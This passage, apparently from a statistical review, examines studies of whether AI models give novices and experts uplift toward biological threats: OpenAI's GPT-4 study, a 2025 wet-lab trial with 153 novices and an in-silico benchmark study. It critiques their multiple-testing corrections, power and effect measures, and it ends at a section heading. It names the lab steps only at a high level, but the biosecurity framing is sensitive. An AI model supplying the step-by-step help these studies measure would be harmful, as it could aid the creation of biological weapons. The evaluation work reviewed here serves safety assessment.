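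But OpenAI presented its five metrics side by side without naming one as primary, and it is easier to call accuracy the obvious outcome after seeing that it rose while innovation and speed did not. Frane also rejects the common view that planning a test in advance exempts it from correction. If any of several planned tests could produce the headline, the risk of a false positive is still inflated. Testing a total score for each of the five metrics in two cohorts would make ten tests, for a threshold of 0.005. The footnote gives no p-value, so it doesn't show whether total accuracy would have passed that threshold, or even the threshold of 0.025 for two cohorts. Under ICH E9, 0.025 is the preferred threshold for any one-sided test, because a one-sided test at 0.05 is easier to pass than the usual two-sided one.

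Marcus's other statistical arguments are weaker. He pointed out that experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to succeed at the formulation task, where success meant an accuracy score of at least 8 out of 10. That ratio comes from 4 of 25 experts succeeding with the model and 1 of 25 without it. If the model made no difference and the same five experts would have succeeded either way, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. If one fewer expert had succeeded with the model and one more without it, the ratio would have been 1.5. Marcus also picked this task from five because its ratio was striking, so the winner's curse applies. And the ratio depends on cutting scores at a threshold, which he had just complained, with reason, throws away information.

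He also noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks. Five tossed coins all land tails only once in 32 tries on average, so "even by that crude measure", he wrote, the result was significant. That comparison assumes the five results are independent, but the same 50 experts did every task. If chance put slightly more capable people in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on all five.

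The size of this problem depends on how strongly the five differences are correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the model has no effect. Each task's difference is then the sum of two random parts of equal typical size, one shared by all tasks and one specific to the task. All five differences are positive only if the shared part, with its sign reversed, is smaller than every task-specific part. These six quantities are independent draws from the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be the smallest, and the chance of five positive differences is 1 in 6. It would be 1 in 32 if the differences were uncorrelated.

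The same reasoning weakens a remark Marcus quoted from a colleague, who expected a combined analysis to be "massively significant" because nine of ten comparisons across both cohorts went the same way. At least nine of ten would favour the model by chance about 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but about 8% of the time if those within each cohort had a correlation of 0.5. OpenAI did run one kind of combined analysis, counting the tasks on which each person scored at least 7 or at least 8. The differences for experts were moderately large but not significant.

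One of Marcus's complaints, that OpenAI had not named its statistical test, was mistaken. OpenAI named the test in its appendix and reported there that a second test, the Mann-Whitney U test, gave the same results.

His warning about negative results holds up better. He argued that a study this small could not show that the model was harmless, with or without the Bonferroni correction. "At most a mild uplift" is a rule-out claim, meaning a claim that an effect is below some level, and supporting it requires an upper limit on the effect. If the footnote refers to the experts, the standard error of their 0.88-point gain was no more than about 0.52 points. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval could then have been as high as 1.9 points. OpenAI said that nobody knew how large a gain would be dangerous.

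The scoring may have hidden part of any effect. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that someone who missed an early step but found everything afterwards would score about the same as someone who found nothing. This rule makes practical sense because failure at a basic step would stop a real attempt. But it also lets a single omission change a score sharply, and it hides progress on the later steps.

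The data were suggestive evidence that an unrestricted GPT-4 helped experts find accurate information. They did not show that it helped most with formulation or any other particular task, and they did not rule out an effect larger than "mild". Marcus sensibly proposed a follow-up with a larger group of experts and a single test registered in advance.

### Whether to correct at all

Statisticians had argued for decades before OpenAI's study about whether to correct for many tests. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman opposed any correction in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He argued that reducing false positives makes researchers miss more real associations, and he preferred that they pursue some leads that turn out to be wrong. He also thought routine correction contradicts the basic premise of empirical research, that nature follows regular laws, because it assumes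 that chance explains everything in the data.

Frane answers that finite samples produce misleading associations even if nature is orderly. This matters even when some of the effects are real, because just two true null hypotheses nearly double the risk of a false positive. If a drug could be approved on any of five independent outcomes, a useless drug would be approved 23% of the time. Frane thinks the proper way to avoid missing effects is to recruit more people, and that researchers who can't do so should hold back from firm claims.

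Adding participants to a study like OpenAI's is hard. It is expensive, and OpenAI deliberately kept the number low because each new group would learn more about creating biological threats. Under these constraints, a researcher who follows Frane's advice will often have to report that the study was inconclusive.

Marcus supported his position by quoting a review that said Bonferroni should not be applied "routinely". The review, apparently *When to use the Bonferroni correction* (2014), recommends considering the correction in three situations: when researchers want one verdict on whether all the null hypotheses are true, must avoid a false positive at all costs, or are running many tests without planned hypotheses. OpenAI's study fits these poorly. It involved many tests, but they served one evident purpose, and the company did not consider false positives a greater danger than false negatives.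 However, Frane criticises the review for repeating the claim that a Bonferroni correction can test only whether all the null hypotheses are true together. The method also permits a conclusion about each one.

Gelman and colleagues reject the choice between correcting and not correcting. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting the direction or size of an effect badly wrong. Their remedy is partial pooling, which means estimating all the effects together so that noisy estimates move towards the overall average. In a simple version,

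estimate = (d/s² + a/t²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/t²)

where d is the measured effect on one task, s is its standard error, a is the average effect over all tasks, and t is the standard deviation of the true effects from task to task. Suppose one task shows a gain of 2 points with a standard error of 1, the average gain is 0.8, and t is 0.5. The estimate falls to about 1.0. If the standard error were only 0.25, it would stay near 1.8. Bonferroni would have left the estimate at 2 in both cases and widened the confidence interval.

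For OpenAI's five tasks, this method would have used the consistent pattern across tasks as evidence, which the 50 separate tests ignored. But five tasks are too few to estimate t well, and if the estimate is too small, the method pulls the result for a task where the model is dangerous too far towards the harmless average. The method also helps only researchers who use it. Gelman admitted in *In one of life's horrible ironies* (2014) that he now spent a lot of time worrying about multiple comparisons. He and Eric Loken had written a paper arguing that they can be a problem even when researchers state their hypothesis in advance and don't search the data for significant results. If the choice of analysis depends on the data, different data would have led to a different test, and the p-value does not account for that.

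Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026), in *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, collected contradictory advice from the literature, ranging from never correcting for multiple tests to always correcting in some fields. They propose correcting if, and only if, the report gives some results more emphasis because their p-values are small. In their example, a company tests three doses of a drug, and only the third gives a significant result. If the company recommends that dose, it must correct for three tests, even if it insists that each dose was a separate question. It need not correct if it reports all three p-values and recommends nothing.

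The rule supports only part of Marcus's argument. A test of total accuracy needs no correction if OpenAI would have featured it whatever the result. The formulation task does need one, because nobody would have singled it out if its ratio had been ordinary. Marcus chose the task for its ratio, not its p-value, but Hoffmann and colleagues extend the idea to any result that attracts attention by being extreme. The rule is weak because it relies on researchers being honest about their intentions. They can convince themselves that they always meant to feature whichever result came out best, and only registration in advance prevents this.

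Hoffmann and colleagues also say their rule does not help when people run significance tests hoping to confirm that there is no effect, as often happens with the safety of new drugs. For that purpose, ICH E9 prefers confidence intervals, because they show when a result is imprecise. Dropping the correction would therefore have fixed only part of the problem with OpenAI's study.

### What a missed effect costs

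OpenAI had its own doubts about its method. It wanted the study to serve as a tripwire, a test that would signal when a model required caution and further testing. The company wrote that many modern statistical methods aim to limit false positives, but that in tests of model risk false negatives are "potentially much more costly" because they make a tripwire unreliable. It still based its main conclusion on a correction that reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

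Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, argue that every method implies some judgement about how harmful false positives and false negatives are, even if researchers don't state it. In their view, Bonferroni makes sense only if real effects are very unlikely and false positives are vastly worse than false negatives, to the point that a power of a few percent is acceptable. They also reject never adjusting, because unadjusted results from a broad search for weak effects are likely to be very misleading.

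In OpenAI's study, lowering the threshold for one test from 0.05 to 0.001 reduces the chance of a false positive by 4.9 percentage points if there is no effect, but raises the chance of a false negative by about 46 points if there is a medium effect. If q is the probability, before the study, that the effect is real, the stricter threshold is worthwhile only if a false positive is more than about 9.3 × q/(1 − q) times as bad as a false negative.

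| Probability that the effect is real | How costly a false positive must be, relative to a false negative |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 9 times as costly |
| 10% | About as costly |
| 1% | More than a tenth as costly |

In 2024, it was plausible that a chatbot willing to answer dangerous questions would help biologists find information. If a real effect was as likely as not, the full correction would have been right only if a false alarm were nine times as bad as a missed danger, and OpenAI believed nearly the reverse. A false alarm can lead a company to restrict a useful model, and people may start to ignore alarms that keep proving false. But the first response to an alarm can be another test, as it can with drug side effects.

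Incentives support the same conclusion. Frane suspects that arguments against correction are popular because academics need significant results to publish. A strict correction makes significant results harder to get, which restrains academics but helps a company that tests its own product and would prefer a non-significant result. OpenAI did, however, publish its data and the footnote that let others challenge its conclusion.

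### Later studies

OpenAI changed the design in its next test of this kind, reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It assigned experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only GPT-4o that did not refuse. The tasks covered the same five stages, and OpenAI reported the results as pass rates. Because novices as well as experts could receive the unrestricted model, this design could separate the effect of expertise from that of safeguards, which the first could not.

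Researchers have still not settled on one approach to correction. The 2026 attack-planning trial by Gupta and colleagues used Bonferroni again, while the laboratory trial with 153 novices made no correction. In a table of earlier work, Gupta and colleagues summarize the GPT-4 study's finding as "At most mild uplift; not sig. after correction". The table omits the fact that total accuracy was significant before correction.

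Others no longer treat statistical significance as the main goal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study of people who had never worked in a biology laboratory, recommends that future trials focus on how AI helps. Walsh had similarly suggested, about the OpenAI study, that researchers look at which steps participants failed and why. Such evidence could show what kind of help a model gives even when a trial is too small to measure how much it helps.

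But some developers still treat a non-significant result as good news. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a trial of whether Beam, a new model, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3, an existing model, did. The result was not statistically significant. The developers acknowledge a small sample and a significant outlier, but still write that they "can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices. The trial does not support that conclusion, because two models can perform alike when both help a great deal, and in a sample that small, even a large difference between them could easily fail to reach significance.

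## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

OpenAI's participants only had to write answers, but in the summer of 2025 the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners do real laboratory work. The main result was that 5.2% of the people with AI completed three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. But in one of the three, cell culture, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others.

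### The design and the results

Hong and colleagues recruited adults in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

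Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They worked alone, using low-risk materials, on five tasks that together imitate the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from the two groups, so the scientists assessing them did not know who had used AI.

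The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, explains that someone who failed at any one of these could not construct a virus.

| | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio (95% confidence interval) | P-value |
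|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
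| RNA quantification (extension) | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The p-values are one-sided. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead on the main outcome.

### How a combined outcome hides a gain in one step

When a project has several independent steps, their success rates multiply. With three steps at 50% each, 12.5% of people finish. If AI raises the success rate of one step by 15 points, to 65%, the share who finish rises by less than 4 points, to about 16% (0.65 × 0.5 × 0.5).

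The ratio is 1.3 in both cases, so on that scale the effect is as large as before. It is much harder to detect, though, because fewer people succeed. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly

n = 6.18 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with AI, and 6.18 is the square of 1.645 + 0.842, the z-values for the 5% threshold and for 80% power. For the single step, this comes to about 130 people per arm. For the whole project, it comes to about 1,080.

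Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and about 75 people per arm would have given 90% power to detect that difference. After the trial, they recalculated the power using the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%. The trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, because it had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

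The multiplication rule is only approximate here because the tasks were not independent. If they had been, about 1% of the internet group would have finished all three, instead of 6.6%. People who were good at one task tended to be good at the others, and nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture. This dependence can make a gain even harder to see, because if AI helps weaker participants succeed at cell culture but they then fail at cloning, the combined outcome doesn't change.

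Completing all three tasks was still a sensible main outcome, since an attacker who needs every step gains nothing from finishing two. But too few participants completed all three for this outcome to show whether AI had helped with individual tasks.

### The participants who stayed

In the main analysis, Hong and colleagues counted all participants in their assigned groups and treated those who left early as failures. They also ran a per-protocol analysis, which includes only participants who followed the study plan, in this case the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, 51 of 64 people with AI (79.7%) succeeded at cell culture, compared with 40 of 64 without it (62.5%). The p-value was 0.025, down from 0.059 in the main analysis.

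This is weaker evidence than the main analysis, despite the smaller p-value. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but people then decide whether to keep attending, and having AI may affect that decision. Suppose AI is useless, and 60 of 100 people succeed in each group. If ten struggling people in the AI group get discouraged by bad advice and leave, while nobody leaves the other group, the success rate among those who stay is 67% with AI and 60% without, an apparent gain of 7 percentage points even though AI helped nobody succeed.

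There is no clear sign that this happened. The analysis excluded 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the internet group, including two from each group who had succeeded at cell culture. But the people excluded from the two groups could still have differed, even though their numbers were similar. The researchers highlighted this analysis only where its results differed materially from those of the main one, which was the case only for cell culture.

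The per-protocol analysis estimates how much AI helps someone who persists, which is relevant because a determined attacker would presumably persist. But this estimate is less reliable than the full trial's estimate of the effect across all participants.

### Four tasks and no correction

Hong and colleagues treated success at each of the four tasks after the warm-up as a secondary outcome. They did not correct for testing four outcomes, because each reflected "a distinct laboratory skill" and they thought a correction would be too conservative. This is reasonable for a trial that already had low statistical power. They also published every result, so readers can apply their own correction.

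However, they single out cell culture in the abstract as the most notable result. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, results that get more emphasis because of their small p-values need a correction for multiple testing. The Bonferroni threshold for four tests would be 0.0125, and neither 0.059 nor 0.025 is below it. The paper's discussion nevertheless states that AI access "did improve cell culture performance", which is more than the main analysis supports.

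Even without correction, whether the cell culture result is statistically significant depends on the choice of test. The researchers registered a z-test but switched to Fisher's exact test, which works better when successes are rare. They switched before they knew which participants had used AI, and the change was clearly right for the main outcome. But successes were common in cell culture, and the z-test would have given a p-value of about 0.04 there, so it would be a mistake to read much into which side of 0.05 the result falls on.

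The AI group also did better on other measures of the same task. They succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average (p = 0.02) and typically needed three attempts instead of four. These results make a real benefit more plausible, but they are not independent confirmation because they come from the same people doing the same task.

Testing whether AI helped more with cell culture than with the other tasks requires an interaction test. A rough one, comparing the odds ratios for all five tasks, gives a p-value of about 0.7. It ignores that the same people did every task, but allowing for a moderate correlation between their results would not make the difference significant. The researchers also hadn't expected this pattern when they planned the trial, since they assumed that AI would raise success by 5 percentage points in cell culture, 27 in cloning and 21 in virus production.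 By the standards that medical reviewers use for subgroup claims, the claim that AI helps most with cell culture would have low credibility, though there is better evidence that it gave some help there.

### Partial pooling and the typical task

Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks using partial pooling, the method that Gelman and colleagues recommend instead of corrections. The simple formula for it, rearranged to show how far each result moves, is

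estimate = a + (d − a) × t² ÷ (t² + s²)

where, as before, d is the measured effect on one task, s its standard error, a the average effect and t the standard deviation of the true effects. The fraction at the end is the share of a task's distance from the average that survives. If the true effects hardly differ (a small t) or the measurement is noisy (a large s), little of it does.

The average gain over the five tasks was 5.0 percentage points. The table applies the formula to two of those tasks, using two possible values of t.

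| | Measured gain | Standard error | Estimate if t is 5 points | Estimate if t is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 13.6 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 10.3 |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 | 6.1 | 1.8 | −0.7 |

Cell culture's lead shrinks in both cases. AI appears to help or hurt cloning depending on the choice of t, and five tasks provide little information about t.

In their own model, the researchers used odds instead of percentage points and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model and its starting assumptions are right. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

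The raw ratio for completing the core tasks was 0.79, but the statistical model estimates a positive effect because AI users did better on four of the five tasks, and it treats success at one task as evidence about the others. This makes better use of the data than six separate tests. But Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, because so few people had completed the tasks, and it assumes that AI's help with micropipetting is evidence about its help with cloning. Their reading of the participants' chats with the AI models gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the AI models often gave wrong answers about cloning.

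### Why the upper limit does not cover the strongest task

The researchers conclude that their result probably rules out effects above 2.6-fold. That limit applies to a typical task, so the effect could be larger on the task where AI helps most.

Under the model, a new task has about a 2.5% chance of an effect above the upper limit. If constructing a weapon involved 20 such tasks, and their effects were independent, the chance that at least one exceeded the limit would be about 40%. Much of the uncertainty concerns the average effect, which all the tasks share, so the true chance would be lower than 40% but still higher than 2.5%. The intervals for single tasks are also wider when researchers estimate them without pooling, extending to 3.3-fold for virus production and 4.4-fold for RNA quantification.

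The largest possible ratio also depends on how hard the task is. Because 78% of the internet group succeeded at micropipetting, AI could not have multiplied the success rate by more than 1.3. In cell culture, the maximum was 1.8. An effect of 2.6 was possible only in the three harder tasks, where the trial provided the least information. The model also assumes that the effect on a new task comes from the same distribution as the effects on these five, but AI may help much more with a task that involves little manual work.

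### Progress that stopped short of success

Most people failed the harder tasks, so a simple count of successes ignores most of what they did. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of cloning. For each task, the researchers estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further.

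The lead in 21 of the 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps, like the five tasks in OpenAI's study, are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead carries over into later steps, and the same people did all the tasks. The probabilities are a better summary, and they point to a real but uncertain benefit.

How much this progress matters in practice depends on how much time someone has. Someone who gets halfway through cloning has produced nothing, but might succeed with a few more months. The researchers suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible, but an eight-week trial could not test it.

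### Which participants benefited

The trial's overall results could also hide a large effect on one type of person. Hong and colleagues looked for this only in cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the other tasks. In interaction tests, they found no significant sign that AI's effect varied with nonverbal reasoning (p = 0.90), previous biology experience (p = 0.27), previous experience with AI (p = 0.12) or the number of YouTube searches (p = 0.38).

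These tests had little power, as interaction tests usually do. For example, the researchers estimated that each standard deviation of previous AI experience multiplied the odds ratio for AI's benefit by 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 1.16. That range includes both a steep decline in the benefit and a slight increase. The YouTube result is also hard to interpret because people searched during the trial, when having AI could already have changed how much they needed videos.

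Higher reasoning scores were associated with success to a similar degree in both groups, with odds ratios of 1.95 in the internet group and 1.84 in the AI group, and the interaction test showed no difference. But the association was significant only in the internet group (p = 0.020, versus p = 0.075 in the AI group), so a reader who compared only the p-values could easily wrongly infer that AI makes up for weaker reasoning.

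With both groups combined, each additional standard deviation of reasoning ability nearly doubled the odds of success. An unusually able novice may therefore be much more likely to succeed than the average participant, even if AI helps both equally.

### Whether cell culture was the bottleneck

Cell culture had the largest gain in percentage points, but it was also the easiest of the core tasks. More than half of the internet group completed it without AI, compared with 18% for cloning and 12% for virus production. Even perfect help could therefore have multiplied the success rate by only 1.8 for cell culture, compared with 5.4 for cloning and 8.4 for virus production.

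The AI group appears to have lost its lead at cloning. Virus production required success at cell culture first, so everyone who produced virus had passed two of the three core tasks. There were 14 such people with AI and 9 without it. Only 4 of the 14 also succeeded at cloning, compared with 5 of the 9. These numbers are small enough that chance could explain the reversal.

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), based on the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the cloning task. They found that only 29 people had a plan that could have worked when they made their last attempt. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them completed the task, so manual skill looked like the main obstacle.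 But many of the 56 had asked for several options, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones.

That raises the apparent success rate of the hands-on work from 12 of 56 (21%) to as much as 12 of 29 (41%). If all 60 people who requested any materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 people with AI would have completed cloning, instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, much of the failure seems to have come from choices made on a computer, where Rodriguez and colleagues had expected AI to be particularly useful. They found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025.

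The task with no measured gain may be more informative for predicting risk than the one with the largest gain. Cloning stopped most of the AI group, so better advice on it could help more people finish than further improvement in cell culture would.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. If so, a gain in a basic skill could matter more than its place in this sequence suggests. The trial partly supports them, since most novices learned cell culture from ordinary online sources. But Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. An attacker would have to manage without that help, so the main obstacle could lie outside the five tasks.

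### Forecasts, replies and later laboratory work

The result surprised most of those who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

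The trial shows that the forecasters were wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI, but it doesn't settle whether they were wrong about how much AI would help. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 4 succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for the group's success rate. The forecast of 27% was therefore clearly too high for these tasks and these eight weeks. But the median forecasts also imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.3, and the trial doesn't rule this out, because its confidence interval for that ratio extends to 2.62.

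Their views on risk changed modestly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A modest change seems about right, because the trial makes a very large effect unlikely but can't rule out a doubling.

Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, seem less reassuring. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM", and those who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. But AISI gives no success rates for these studies and no results for a comparison group, so the findings do not show how much AI helped. The link between use and success may also arise because more motivated people both use the model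 more and work harder in the laboratory. In the Active Site trial, heavier use of AI did not significantly predict success at cell culture, though the estimate was too imprecise to exclude a substantial link.

AISI reported that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those without it (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). An odds ratio overstates the ratio of success rates when success is common. If 20% of people succeeded without AI, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% succeeded with it, which is 2.7 times as many. The effect is still far larger than any in Active Site's main results, but the participants did not have to carry out the protocols they wrote.

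*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary, compares the Active Site trial with *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested novices on computer-based work. Researchers do not yet know how well such tests predict laboratory performance. In October 2026, University of Virginia researchers received a grant to study this question, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

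One of the trial's senior authors works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and wrote a post there about the trial's lessons. METR (2026) warns that the trial directly covered only one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work, and may have underestimated what AI can do in practice. Participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, but the author considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

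If 5% of the internet group and 25% of the AI group completed the core tasks, a repeat of the same size would almost certainly detect the difference. Parry and colleagues found that such a result would raise the median estimate of outbreak risk to 0.7%. But after seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only about 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat. Detecting a difference between 5% and 7% would take about 1,700 people in each group.

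## One multiplier for eight biology benchmarks

Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based biology tasks than in Active Site's laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. It pools results from eight benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. On individual benchmarks, the result ranged from a more than fivefold gain to no gain.

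### The two groups of participants

Zhang and colleagues classed ten participants as having no science or engineering background, although one was studying computer science. Over two months, these ten did the six question-based benchmarks, alternating from task to task between using AI and using only the internet. Because each person worked both ways, differences in ability largely cancel out. Another 47 people had a science or engineering background and could program. They did the coding tasks in the other two benchmarks, usually one task per person, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. *From Protocol to Pipette* calls the study a randomised trial, but that description fits only this second group.

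The study's figures for tasks and participants per task imply about 454 attempts, of which the ten people without a science background made 394 (87%). Hundreds of answers can show fairly precisely how AI affected these ten people, but they reveal much less about anyone else. If AI's true benefit typically varied between people by a factor of 1.75, the average over ten people would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, however many questions they answered.

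The ten people's results on different benchmarks are probably positively correlated, as they were in OpenAI's study. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) shows that ignoring this correlation makes an average look more precise than it is. Zhang and colleagues do not say which statistical model produced 4.16, so readers cannot check whether its confidence interval accounts for it.

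The ten may also have been unusual. Most were in-person staff, and some participants in the study had experience evaluating AI models or writing prompts for them. They earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat or to persist, and they could stop when they felt they were no longer making progress. If people gave up sooner without AI, some of the measured gain came from extra effort. McCaslin and colleagues warn that incentives can dramatically affect performance in such studies.

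### Odds ratios and ratios of rates

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. At a success rate of 50%, the odds are 1, and at 80% they are 4. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, while a ratio of rates divides one group's success rate by another's.

Accuracy in the study rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The odds rose from 0.053 (5 ÷ 95) to 0.205 (17 ÷ 83), a factor of 3.9. Rounding probably explains the difference between 3.9 and 4.16. For example, unrounded rates of 4.75% and 17.2% would give an odds ratio of 4.16 and a ratio of rates of 3.6.

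If p₀ is the success rate without AI, the conversion is

ratio of rates = odds ratio ÷ (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio)

The same odds ratio can therefore describe very different changes:

| Success without AI | Success with AI, if the odds ratio is 4.16 | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns in its handbook that published studies quite often present an odds ratio as if it were a ratio of rates, and that this always exaggerates the effect. The exaggeration is modest in this study because accuracy without AI was low, but it matters for comparisons with the laboratory trial, where Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of rates of 1.42. The comparable figure here is about 3.5. At a starting accuracy of 5%, the odds ratio's confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 becomes 2.4 to 5.3 as a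 ratio of rates.

### Results on single benchmarks

Novices with AI scored higher on seven of the eight benchmarks. The table shows three of the gains and the exception. The figures in its last column are approximate because they use average scores as success rates.

| Test | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points | Ratio of scores | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
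| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| One coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 | 17.5 |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Which benchmark shows the largest gain depends on how the gain is measured. The coding task had the largest gain in points and the largest odds ratio, while the Virology Capabilities Test had the largest ratio of scores. Zhang and colleagues call the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test the most extreme case, with a roughly fourfold increase, but their scores give larger ratios for both the coding task and the Virology Capabilities Test.

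A few answers can also change a ratio a lot when almost nobody succeeds without AI. If about 60 of the answers on the Virology Capabilities Test came from people without AI, their score of 5.1% means about three correct answers. Two more correct answers would have cut the ratio from 5.4 to about 3.3, while the gain would have fallen only from 23 percentage points to 19.

On another coding task, both groups scored zero. This result has no odds ratio, and Cochrane recommends leaving such studies out of a pooled ratio because they contain no information about relative effects. The zero is still useful for a safety assessment because it suggests that AI did not make the task easy. But only about 15 people attempted each coding task. If seven of them had AI and all seven failed, the true success rate with AI could be as high as 35%.

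### The long-form virology task

AI gave no measurable advantage on long-form virology, a six-part task that took up to 13 hours. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper. Participants then had to interpret one document instead of searching the literature, which AI could have sped up. The explanation is plausible, but the study cannot test it because nobody did the task without the paper.

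The researchers admit two other flaws, both of which distort the comparison between people and AI models. The instructions for human participants left out a required element worth three of the ten grading criteria in the last part, so the researchers graded people on the other seven. And when they tested four AI models alone, two refused most or all of the prompts and received zeros. The missing element doesn't explain why the two human groups scored alike, because both had the same instructions. The zeros don't explain it either, although refusals could also have reduced the help that participants got.

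The average also hides differences within the task. The AI group did significantly better on the fourth part, the groups were level on the first, and the internet group did better on the second, third and fifth. With six parts to compare, some of these differences could easily be noise.

With about 15 people, the study also could not rule out a substantial benefit. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −27 to +18 points. McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to state what a small study does and does not have the power to show.

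Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, writes in its summary of the study that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks. That was true of one coding task with a five-hour limit, but the longest task showed no gain.

### Predicting the effect on a new benchmark

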